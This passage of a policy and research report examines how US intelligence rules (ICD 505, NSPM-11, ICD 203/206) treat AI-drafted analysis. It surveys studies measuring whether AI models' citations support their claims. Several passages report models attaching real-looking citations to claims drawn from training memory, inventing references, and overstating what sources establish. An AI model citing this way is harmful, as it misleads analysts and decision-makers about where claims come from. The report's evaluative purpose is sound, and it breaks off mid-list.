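Agencies must also tell recipients when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive, for example through a watermark. They can leave out the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. ODNI does not define "substantially" or require the notice to mark individual sentences, so an agency could comply by putting "Produced with AI" at the top of the port warning. Readers would know to be careful, but the label would apply to the sound sentence about dredging as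 well as the unsupported one about insurance. As more analysts use AI for at least part of their work, such labels will also appear on more products, until readers have little reason to notice them.

The third provision comes closest to claim-level provenance. It requires agencies to maintain data traceability between AI inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable", which depends on the system. Software can easily record that documents A to F went into a model and that four sentences came out, and an agency could reasonably call this traceability. The record would narrow the possible sources to six documents but would not link the insurance sentence to any of them. It would also miss that sentence's true origin, the model's training memory, because such software does not record it as an input.

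Finally, agencies must design and deploy AI, "when relevant", so that personnel can meet analytic standards such as ICD 203 and ICD 206. A drafting tool that returned the source passage for each sentence would help an analyst write the endnotes those directives call for. The requirement makes the people who buy and build the software partly responsible, which is sensible because an analyst can't add a record that the software never kept. ODNI doesn't specify how an agency should test whether a tool meets the requirement.

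The directive applies the word "provenance" to AI models rather than to the claims they produce. Agencies must track the provenance of each model throughout its life and enter it in a central registry. These records could help an investigator find out which model an analyst used at a given time, but they would not show where the model got a claim.

When agencies cannot connect an AI output with its source, the directive's classification rules make them assume the most sensitive source they cannot rule out. If an AI system has a reasonable potential to reveal secret data to which it has been exposed, its outputs take the highest classification of all that data, unless established guidance justifies another marking. For example, if such a system had worked on a secret report about the port, its sentence about dredging could be marked secret even if it came straight from a log that the harbour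 master publishes online.

#### The exemption for free public tools

Most of ICD 505 does not apply to AI that is free and generally available to the public, if an agency uses it on the same terms as the public, has not modified it and complies with the law. A paid subscription or a version adapted for an agency is therefore still covered.

If an analyst pasted six public documents into a free chatbot and used its draft of the port warning, the directive's duties to notify recipients and maintain traceability would not apply. ICD 203 and ICD 206 would still cover the finished product, and ICS 206-01 would still call for a citation of the tool. The exemption makes sense for a search engine or a free translation service that an officer uses for routine work. It is harder to defend for drafting, because an agency can't require the operator of a free website to keep records that the agency might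 need later.

One provision, which applies even to the free tools, requires the intelligence community to set up a framework for managing AI risks, including restrictions on use and minimum safety practices. ODNI took the framework's minimum content from a presidential memorandum that has since been revoked.

### What did the 2026 memorandum revoke?

President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, with a companion framework on AI risks. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Trump, "rescinds and replaces" that memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not mention ICD 505, so whether that directive is still in force depends partly on what "associated guidance" means.

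The companion framework almost certainly falls within the phrase. ICD 505 is a harder case. ODNI wrote that the directive advances the goals of the Biden memorandum, which makes it sound associated. But the directive's stated authority comes from the National Security Act, the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2023, and the executive order that has governed the intelligence agencies since 1981. NSPM-11 also orders agency heads to update their existing policies, which would make little sense if those policies had already lapsed.

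Public lists suggest that ICD 505 is still in force. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, as stored in July 2026, includes both ICD 505 and ICS 206-01, but the page is an archive that ODNI no longer updates. It also carries a notice that policies are "under review for compliance with Executive direction". An independent list, the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, marks two directives on diversity and gender identity as withdrawn in January 2025, but not ICD 505.

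The directive therefore seems to remain in force, with some of its contents missing:

| Duty in ICD 505 | Does it rely on the revoked memorandum? |
|---|---|
| Personnel answer for analysis done with AI | No |
| Agencies tell recipients when AI produced or shaped data | No |
| Agencies keep inputs and outputs traceable | No |
| AI systems let personnel meet ICD 203 and ICD 206 | No |
| Agencies assess the impact of their AI systems | Yes, in part |
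| A common risk framework sets restrictions and minimum practices | Yes, for its minimum content |

The revocations weakened the provisions on sourcing less than those on risk. But the exemption for free tools is now wider in practice, because the revoked texts specified what the one duty that still applied to those tools required.

NSPM-11 itself has no rule on citing or tracing what a model produces. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure". A drafting tool could meet that definition without keeping sources if its requirements did not include them. The memorandum keeps human accountability and assigns it to commanders and agency heads.

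In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz sees more continuity than change in Trump's memorandum. He argues that its emphasis on human responsibility matches the Biden memorandum, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, adds that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. The privacy group EPIC is more hostile, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. On sourcing, Horowitz's view fits better, because the old duties remain and Trump's memorandum adds none.

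#### What has come since

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. Standard methods for testing such AI and a training curriculum for its users were due a month later. It is not clear whether officials have issued the governance policy, and some of the material may be classified. Agencies do not have to revise their own rules until the new guidance exists.

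Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio in October, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). He now leads the administration's wider AI policy and has authority over ICD 505, so he is well placed to revise the directive.

Any rule that replaces ICD 505 may use a different term for artificial intelligence, so a search for "artificial intelligence" alone could miss it. *State Department orders staff to call AI 'super intelligence'* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in official language, and that a State Department cable extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and job titles.

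### Should the tradecraft standards change?

ICD 203 predates today's language models and does not explicitly discuss the role of technology. Gerald McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, called for an update before ICS 206-01 or ICD 505 appeared. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) asked what a generative tool would have to do to meet two of the nine standards: separating information from assumptions and judgments, and analysing alternatives.

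For the first, a tool would have to cite its source documents, so that an analyst could check the information and recreate the finding, and mark any words taken directly from a record, for instance with quotation marks. It would also have to report facts without mixing in interpretation. McMahon imagines a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drives through red lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and stops at the roadside. A tool that reports only that the suspect drove "evasively" has replaced the facts with an interpretation. It should give the facts first, then say that they may indicate counter-surveillance, and cite a source that describes counter-surveillance.

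McMahon also wants the tool's assumptions to be consistent and open to revision. If a new report showed that somebody else had been driving, the tool should change its finding. It must make plausible judgments that fit the evidence, and distinguish them from the information and assumptions behind them. To meet the standard on alternatives, the tool must offer at least one other plausible explanation, state the assumptions behind it, and explain why it was less persuasive.

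These tests are useful, and the one on exact wording would have exposed the worst sentence in the port warning. A tool that had to quote document D would have put "under review" beside "lost its insurance". Some of the other tests are easier to pass than they look. The insurance claim could pass them because it is plausible and fits the other evidence well. A model can also list assumptions and a rejected alternative after settling on its conclusion. McMahon comes closer to this problem when he asks agencies to adopt the principles for explainable AI from NIST, the US standards body. One of these is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. Experiments can test whether today's models are able to do that.

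His larger concern is who owns the analysis. He wants ICD 203 to make clear that the human analyst owns it and must understand a tool well enough to explain its results. ICD 505 has since adopted the principle of human accountability, but it does not change the text of ICD 203.

#### More disclosure

Some reformers want finished products to disclose more than a watermark does. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, an online national security publication, proposes that the tradecraft standards cover the data that went into an AI system, the prompts, and the reasons for choosing one model over another. It calls for building these requirements into the tools and describes ICD 505 as only a partial answer.

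A still stricter rule would make analysts separate what the model contributed from what they wrote themselves. Busy reviewers would then know which paragraphs to read with more suspicion, since model prose sounds confident and coherent whether or not it is right. After a failure, the agency could also check whether the error began with the model or the analyst.

A model may influence an analyst before there is any text to label. Suppose an analyst asks a model what could close the port, and it suggests insurance trouble, bad weather and a labour dispute. The analyst investigates those three and writes every word of the assessment. A sentence-by-sentence disclosure would show no AI contribution, although the model's answer determined which explanations received attention and which, such as sabotage, did not. Publishing the prompts and answers would reveal this influence, but it would also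 add a lot of material that few policymakers are likely to read.

#### Rigour and relevance

The same essay in The Cipher Brief argues that rigid tradecraft has drawbacks. Analysis that arrives after a decision, or has no bearing on one, is useless however well sourced it is. Yet relevance to the customer is only the fifth of nine tradecraft standards, on the sixth page of an eight-page directive, while the endnote formatting instructions are about as detailed as a publisher's style manual. The essay warns that tradecraft can turn into a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise".

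Competition makes this more urgent. Anyone with a credit card can now buy satellite images, and private companies sell AI-enabled analysis to governments. A policymaker who has to wait for an agency's fully sourced paper may instead use a company's dashboard that has no endnotes. On this view, demanding too much of the agencies could leave decisions based on worse sourcing than before. William Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, gives a similar warning in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, published on the agency's website, arguing that without change the intelligence community could become obsolete "before it knows it".

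That argument is a good one against elaborate formatting but a weaker one against sourcing itself, and the essay doesn't use it against sourcing. It treats rigour and transparency as strengths the agencies can offer and commercial rivals may not. A policymaker who gets the port warning early, and reroutes a convoy because the operator has reportedly lost its insurance, has received fast and relevant intelligence that may be false.

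The CIA's leaders put more weight on speed. "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach", its director, John Ratcliffe, said, according to *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). He thinks no such approach exists, so the agency must move fast, take sensible risks and correct its course as it learns. Liberty Nation News reports that his deputy, Michael Ellis, has told a conference that AI has already written an intelligence report, and that he has called AI a co-worker. The strategic reason for speed, according to NSPM-11, is that rival states are adopting AI for intelligence and war with little regard for human oversight.

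Ratcliffe is right that no approach is free of risk. Human analysts produced the 2002 estimate on Iraq without language models, and an agency that delays still has the mistakes and omissions of its existing methods. Using the tools is also one of the better ways to find out where they fail. But an agency can correct its course only if it notices an error and can find everything the error affected. If the insurance claim turned out to be false, the CIA would need to know which other products had repeated it and whether they had taken it from document D, the port warning or the same model. Fast adoption therefore needs better records than cautious adoption, because mistakes will spread further before anybody catches them.

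Software might keep those records without slowing the analyst down. Another contributor to The Cipher Brief points out that the finished document usually leaves out the most important parts of an analyst's work, such as the hypotheses considered and the biases weighed. With AI tools, an analyst could carry out and record each step quickly, and the agency could deliver a searchable, auditable log instead of a bare summary. This would answer much of the complaint that rigour takes too long.

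Such a log would record only the steps the software can observe. For the port warning, it might show that the model opened document D and wrote the sentence about insurance two seconds later. The entries would look the same whether the claim came from the document or from the model's training data.

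## Do the sources a model cites support what it says?

Checking whether a source supports a claim is easier than establishing whether the claim came from that source, and researchers have measured support many times since 2023. In recent studies of models that search the web, most citations lead to real pages on the right subject. The share of claims or citations that fail a check for support varies from about one in ten to well over half, partly because the systems differ and researchers count in different ways.

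### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined the two standard measures. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. A system that cites many irrelevant pages alongside the supporting ones would have high recall and low precision.

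Hannah Rashkin and colleagues developed a test of whether a source supports a statement, which they call attribution to identified sources. The judge puts "according to" and the source in front of the statement and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree. For example, "According to document A, dredging at the port stopped on 3 May" passes if document A supports that claim, and "According to document D, the operator has lost its insurance" fails if document D doesn't support it.

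The port warning has three factual sentences and four citations. Documents A, B and C support the sentences about dredging and the survey ships, but document D doesn't support the sentence about insurance, which cites it.

- Citation recall = supported sentences ÷ sentences = 2/3, or 67%
- Citation precision = supporting citations ÷ citations = 3/4, or 75%

Neither figure accounts for document C being a copy of document B. The copy raises precision from 2/3 to 3/4, so an analyst who followed ICD 206 and cited only the original report would score lower than one who also cited the copy. Ten more copies would raise precision to 13/14, or 93%.

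Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, come closer to the problem by calculating how many of the listed sources an answer needs to keep all its support. The port facts need document A and either B or C, so one of that pair is redundant. By this measure, C would be just as redundant if it were an independent report that provided valuable confirmation. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, treat the relationship between sources as a separate question and leave it open when evidence is missing, instead of assuming independence. They have tried their procedure only on artificial records, so it is a plan for recording such relationships and can't yet detect a copy.

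The same thing happens in news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) describes answers that credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with stories it had mostly taken from news agencies. The cited page supports what the answer says, but a reader who also finds the agency's version may count one report twice.

Sometimes several citations each support part of a sentence. If the warning had said "Dredging stopped on 3 May and two survey ships left within a week [A][B]", neither document would support the whole sentence, but together they would. Liu and colleagues count both citations as correct. Later researchers have applied a different rule under the same name, citation precision. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a passage counts as correct if it supports some key points of the statement. Document D might well pass under this rule, since it concerns the operator's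 insurance, and the port warning's precision would then rise to 100%.

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search tools in early 2023, and human judges found an average recall of 51.5% and an average precision of 74.5%. The products have since changed too much for these figures to describe current tools. Liu and colleagues also observed that the answers people found most helpful tended to have the least precise citations, and this observation has dated less than the figures. They suspected that some tools copied closely from web pages, which made the citations accurate but the answers less useful. Later in 2023, Tianyu Gao and colleagues published ALCE, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge. Automatic judging made much larger studies affordable.

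### Invented, unsupporting and missing references

The insurance sentence could have gone wrong in three ways, and the two measures barely distinguish them.

| The insurance sentence cites... | Recall | Precision | How a reader finds the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Document G", which does not exist | 2/3 | 3/4 | Looks for document G |
| Document D, which reports only a review | 2/3 | 3/4 | Reads document D |
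| Nothing | 2/3 | 3/3 | Notices a factual claim with no source |

Precision reaches 100% when the model leaves the citation out, so a developer who reports precision alone can improve the score by citing less.

Models invent references mainly when they write them from training memory. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) reports that four of five models produced many broken web addresses, while the one model that searched the web first did not have this problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites other work that puts the rate of invented references at 11% to 57% across commercial models. Such rates depend on how researchers prompt the models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) points out that earlier studies had told the models to supply references, so they couldn't show how often models give false ones without being asked.

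Experts also miss invented references. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, found 50 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR with at least one invented reference that reviewers had not flagged. Still, invented references are the easiest of the three faults for software to catch, especially in an agency where every report has a number in a database.

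Missing references are more common than they look, because readers can assume that a source cited nearby also supports an uncited claim. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, all on medical questions. It found that 20.8% of their 24,060 statements were factual but had no citation. In an example from Yezza and colleagues, Perplexity named five of Vladimir Putin's children without a source, in an answer that cited the Canadian broadcaster CBC for other claims. CBC's reviewer worried that readers would think the names came from CBC.

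A real source that doesn't support the claim, as with document D, is the hardest of the three faults to catch. Stanford HAI describes a model that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for one type of defibrillator but cited a source that discussed only another type. In an answer about French politics, ChatGPT wrote that a possible presidential candidate lacked "experience", but the source suggested a lack of "preparation".

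A cited source can also be out of date. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC page from 2006. The page was real and on the right subject, so a checker that ignored its date might have accepted it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, therefore asks whether a source is adequate for the intended use, as well as whether it exists and supports the claim.

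### How often do citations fail?

An early study of medical answers, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), put 800 questions to seven models and used an automatic checker, SourceCheckup, to assess 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers were not fully supported. These figures may understate the problem, because the 2024 version of the method passed a statement if any source in the answer supported it, even one the model had cited for something else.

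In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists rated 2,709 AI answers to questions about the news. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU reports significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", references that give an impression of thorough research but do not support the claims.

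The EBU's category covers more than whether sources support an answer. It also includes answers with no sources at all, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and they asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, which may have made the task harder and the marking stricter. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

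#### Research agents

A research agent is a model that runs many searches by itself and then writes a long report with citations, which is close to what an analyst might want. In 2025, Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine search tools and research agents. The research mode of OpenAI's GPT-5 did best. It listed no supporting source for 12.5% of its relevant statements, and 79% of its citations were accurate. For Perplexity's research mode, the figures were 97.5% and 58%. The 97.5% may overstate the problem, because it covers less than a quarter of Perplexity's statements. The automatic judge had set aside the rest as irrelevant to the question.

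In 2026, Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159, yet the pages it cited supported only 48% of its claims. A reader who clicks a citation only to check that the page exists and is relevant would miss nearly all of these errors.

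More searching made support worse. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two of the models could call on tools such as web search before writing:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

They attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model drawing on many pages mixes up which fact came from which page. That is plausible but unproven, since a model that has read more may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Their counting rule could also exaggerate the failures, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if it was meant only for the last one. Still, the pattern is a problem for intelligence work, because ICD 203 tells analysts to use all the relevant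 information available, and a model that reads more documents for them may cite those documents less accurately.

#### The newest models

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models in that study, but a November 2026 experiment suggests that their newer models still overstate what sources establish. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers and asked current models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied them. In 43 cases, an answer cited an earlier paper and described it as settling the question or as differing from it in only one important part, such as the method or the outcome measured. An independent check of the papers found 34 of these descriptions wrong.

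This error rate does not apply generally, because Zyskind chose new questions. Papers that came close were rare, so most claims of a close match were bound to be wrong. As in the insurance sentence, though, the models cited real and relevant documents that establish less than the models said they did. When Zyskind had the same models check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions.

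#### Why the figures disagree

Two studies from the same year found very different rates of unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked 98,020 claims, and about 11% lacked sufficient support, according to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026). In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 52.9% of the 12,175 medical statements with readable citations failed the support check. Medical questions may be harder, but the studies also checked support differently. The checker in the larger study accepted a source that implied the claim without stating it. The medical study used HallOumi, a program that estimates the probability that a cited text supports a statement.

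Research agents show a similar spread. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research agent scored 78% and Claude with web search scored 94% on the citation test in the DeepResearch Bench benchmark. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, and none of the 14 models they tested exceeded 77%. A vendor's claim that "94% of citations are accurate" therefore means little unless the buyer knows who judged the citations and what counted as support.

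### How an automatic checker works

A checker first splits the text into claims. "Dredging stopped on 3 May and two survey ships left" contains two, and a checker that tests them separately can pass one and fail the other. Liu and colleagues judged whole sentences, as Google Cloud's tool does, so one unsupported detail fails the whole sentence. Splitting sentences into smaller claims usually gives the same text a higher score, because the supported parts of a failed sentence then count.

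Splitting can also lose claims. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, people reviewed 1,379 claims that software extracted. Only 24 were wrong, but the software missed another 273 facts, about 17% of those in the text. Nobody tests a missed claim, so it can't lower the score.

Next, the checker sets aside sentences that need no source. *DEEPRUBRIC* exempts introductory phrases, transitions, and summaries of claims that already have citations. Liu and colleagues were stricter, requiring a source even for "The Pope is Catholic". *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) applies the same filter before trying to identify which of several cooperating AI agents introduced an error.

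Many claims make no sense alone, so the checker then has to restore the missing context. "Two survey ships left within a week" doesn't say what they left or when the week began. A checker might rewrite it as "Two survey ships left the port within a week of 3 May", and document B would support that if it gave a departure date of 8 May. If the checker wrote "within a week of the end of dredging" instead, the same sentence in the warning might fail because document B never mentions dredging.

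The checker also needs the text of the source. Venkit and colleagues left out about 15% of the web pages because they were paywalled or missing. Counting those pages as failures would have lowered the scores.

Finally, the checker compares the claim with the passage. Some checkers use a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Others give a general-purpose model written instructions, and the wording matters a great deal. The instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) require the model to preserve all conditions, dates and qualifications, and to treat a source that supports only one part of a claim as partial support. A checker that followed them should distinguish "under review" from "lost".

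### How often do checkers agree with people?

How closely automatic judges agree with people varies almost as much as the support figures. In the 2024 medical study, GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. Venkit and colleagues had two people judge 100 pairs of statements and sources, and the correlation with their automatic judge was only 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. If people and software had each marked half the pairs as supported, they would have agreed on about 81 of the 100.

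The checker in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* did much better, matching the human verdict in 98 of 100 cases. It sorted claims under five labels, and the accuracy figures imply that the reviewers looked at twenty verdicts for each. It made no mistakes on the three labels for failed claims, but twenty verdicts per label is a small sample. A checker with a true error rate of 14% would still get all twenty right about one time in twenty. The checker's two mistakes in the study both overstated how well a source supported a claim. Errors in that direction are more dangerous in intelligence work because a wrongly passed claim goes on to the reader, while a wrongly failed one takes up only a few minutes of an analyst's time.

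Human judgment is an imperfect standard too. Doctors disagree about whether a passage supports a statement, and analysts would probably disagree about whether "the insurers are reconsidering their position" supports "the operator may lose its insurance". A model acting as the judge can also favour its own writing, which Onweller and colleagues list as a limitation of their study.

Even an imperfect checker can remove most errors. Another of Zyskind's experiments used questions altered so that no published paper answered them fully. Models rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims about cited papers (87%) and kept 230 of 245 correct ones (94%). Suppose an agency's checker had the same success rates and received 100 claims, 20 of them unsupported. It would reject about 17 of the unsupported claims and 5 of the 80 supported ones. About 78 claims would pass, roughly 3 of them unsupported, so the error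 rate would fall from 20% to about 3%.

That calculation measures only support, not credibility or independence. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) also checks whether the source behind each supported statement is credible, since an answer can be unreliable because its evidence is.

### Why a judgment does not fit the test

The port calculation left out the fourth sentence, "We assess that the port will probably not reopen before winter [A][B]". Including this forecast, which the warning's readers need most, would lower recall to 2/4 and precision to 3/6, both 50%, because the two documents don't state it, separately or together.

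A well-founded forecast would also fail the check. "According to documents A and B, the port will probably not reopen before winter" is false even if the analyst's reasoning is good. The forecast depends on two assumptions, about dredging and the channel, that the documents don't supply. The instructions in *CompareDR* allow several sources to support a claim jointly but forbid the checker to infer missing premises, so a strict checker would reject the sentence. A lenient one might supply the assumptions itself and accept the sentence, which would hide assumptions that ICD 203 tells analysts to state.

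A prediction that a port will stay shut until winter would count as fully supported if the model cited a newspaper columnist who had guessed the same, though the judgment would then rest on the columnist's opinion. A developer who tuned a drafting tool for high citation recall could get one that repeats other people's forecasts and rarely makes its own.

It makes more sense to separate the judgment into its parts. A checker can compare the facts, that the dredging stopped and the ships left, with documents A and B. The analyst has to defend the assumptions and the step from evidence to conclusion.

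Recall should then count only factual claims, but evaluators should also report how many judgments they excluded. Otherwise a model could avoid the test by phrasing a factual claim as a judgment, such as "we assess that the operator has lost its insurance".

### Do these results apply to classified reporting?

None of these studies used classified reports, and Onweller and colleagues say their study excludes systems that cite an organisation's internal documents. Some of the faults should be rarer in an agency. Its documents are in a database, so software can reject a citation to a report that doesn't exist, and a cleared reader won't run into a dead link or a newspaper's paywall. The free assistants in the EBU study are also a poor guide to a system an agency has bought and configured for its own reports.

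The remaining fault, overstating what a real document establishes, could be more common. Intelligence reports contain many qualifications about what a source heard, when, and from whom, and omitting one from a summary can change the meaning. Agencies also hold many similar reports on the same port or ship. In Zyskind's experiment with altered questions, 109 of the 138 wrong claims concerned the published paper that most resembled the question. A report from the previous year on the same operator's insurance could mislead a model in the same way.

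The type of question also matters. EBU's reviewers found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which was still changing, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Threat warnings are more like the earthquake question because they also often deal with changing facts. In the 2024 medical study, GPT-4 with web search did better on questions based on medical reference pages than on questions from an online forum, where only 30% of its answers were fully supported. Many of the forum questions had no clearly defined answer, which is also true of many questions analysts get.

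An agency would have to test its own system on its own reports. If cleared analysts checked 200 factual sentences drawn at random from different products and found that the cited sources supported 160, recall would be 80%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. They should separately count references that are invented, missing or don't support the sentence, because a database lookup can stop the invented ones, but someone has to read the source to find the others.

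## Did the cited source produce the claim?

Sentence 1 of the port warning would pass a support check whether the model took it from document A or stated it from training memory and then cited A because A supported it. Testing citation faithfulness therefore takes an experiment in which someone changes what the model reads and checks whether its output changes.

### Planting words in the wrong document

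Wallat and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2024 on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents and cite them. They took questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries answerable from Wikipedia, and gave the model five passages for each. The model first predicts which passages are relevant and which it should cite, then writes the answer without citations, and finally writes it again with them.

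The researchers took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. A bare phrase adds no evidence, so a model that cites what it used should ignore it. The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those cases, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time for random passages, 57% for passages it had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

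Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in 2026 on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control that measured how often the model cited the same passage with nothing planted in it. For passages already cited elsewhere in the answer, the control rate was 100%, so a high raw rate is uninformative unless the evaluator checks which sentence carries the citation. For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate was zero. Planting four words in these passages moved the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages.

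They also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. The result is unsurprising, since the reward did not depend on which passage an agent cited.

In these experiments, the altered passage does contain the planted words, and Khan and Bhuyan prompted the model to answer only from the passages, so the model might simply have been following instructions when it cited that passage. They acknowledge this possibility and have not examined the cases by hand. The planting test shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory.

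Van Dort and Heuss provide more direct evidence that citing and answering can vary independently. They amplified by a fifth the parts of a small Llama model that promote citation, which restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were correct.

### Changing the fact in the document

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answer came from the passages it was given. They found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had relied on memory. One model answered 1967 when its passages gave that date for the first iPhone. But when its passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model still answered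 1037 and cited two of those passages.

Across six open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims tested came from the model's memory. The four largest models attached citations to 89% to 100% of those claims, about as often as to claims they took from the passages. Readers therefore can't identify claims from memory by looking for missing citations.

The rates depend on the method. The researchers at first left the passage titles unedited, so a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. Correcting the titles cut one model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. The models also rejected large changes more often than small ones, and rejecting an absurd date is reasonable. When the false date was off by only two to five years, the rates for the two models tested were 4.6% and 8.5%. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave a more useful answer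 that included both the planted value and the one it recalled, and flagged that the source looked wrong.

An agency cannot use these rates or Wallat and colleagues' 57% to estimate how often its own system cites unfaithfully. One experiment tested whether stray words prompt a citation, and the other tested whether an answer stays the same despite contrary evidence. Both used short factual questions and models that are now old or small.

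Abbas and colleagues also found that four automatic support checkers did no better than chance at separating memory claims from the rest. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This fits ordinary use but not their own experiment, where they had removed the true value from every passage. The cited passages therefore contradicted the memory claims, and the checkers missed contradictions that a careful reader would have caught. In ordinary use the passage does agree with the claim, so even a perfect reader could not tell that the claim came from memory.

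A product's "faithfulness" score may not measure whether the cited source influenced the answer. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a "Citation Faithfulness" of 0.417 and concludes that frontier models given poor documents answered mostly from what they had learned in training. But the score is based on RAGAs, a toolkit whose faithfulness measure tests whether the documents support the answer, so a model that misread its documents would also score badly.

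### Removing a document

A removal test measures influence more directly. A language model gives each token a probability based on everything before it, and multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of a sentence. Software can delete one document from the input and recalculate the probability of the same sentence. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) does this in one pass per document, without generating new text. It keeps the documents' labels unchanged so renumbered citations don't distort the result, and measures the fall in probability per token so long and short sentences are comparable.

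The figures below are invented, and far higher than real sentence probabilities, which are usually tiny.

| Sentence | Removed | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dredging stopped | A | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 2. Ships left | B | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 2. Ships left | C | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 2. Ships left | B and C | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 3. Insurance lost | D | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Sentence 1 becomes nearly seven times less likely without document A, so it depends heavily on A. The probability of sentence 3 hardly changes without document D, the document it cites. But the analyst should remove all six documents before concluding that sentence 3 came from training memory. If its probability stays near 0.60, the claim didn't depend on the documents and must have come from training memory, the analyst's prompt, or sentences the model had already written.

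Sentence 2 shows why removing one document at a time can mislead. If either B or C is removed, the model still has the other, so each looks irrelevant although the sentence depends on the pair. This is common. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents collected for a single query tend to overlap.

Testing every combination would solve the problem for six documents, which have only 64 subsets. It is impossible for a long report split into 98 sentences, which has 2⁹⁸. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, avoid this by sampling. Their method has three steps:

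1. Choose random subsets of the sources, with each source as likely to be in as out.
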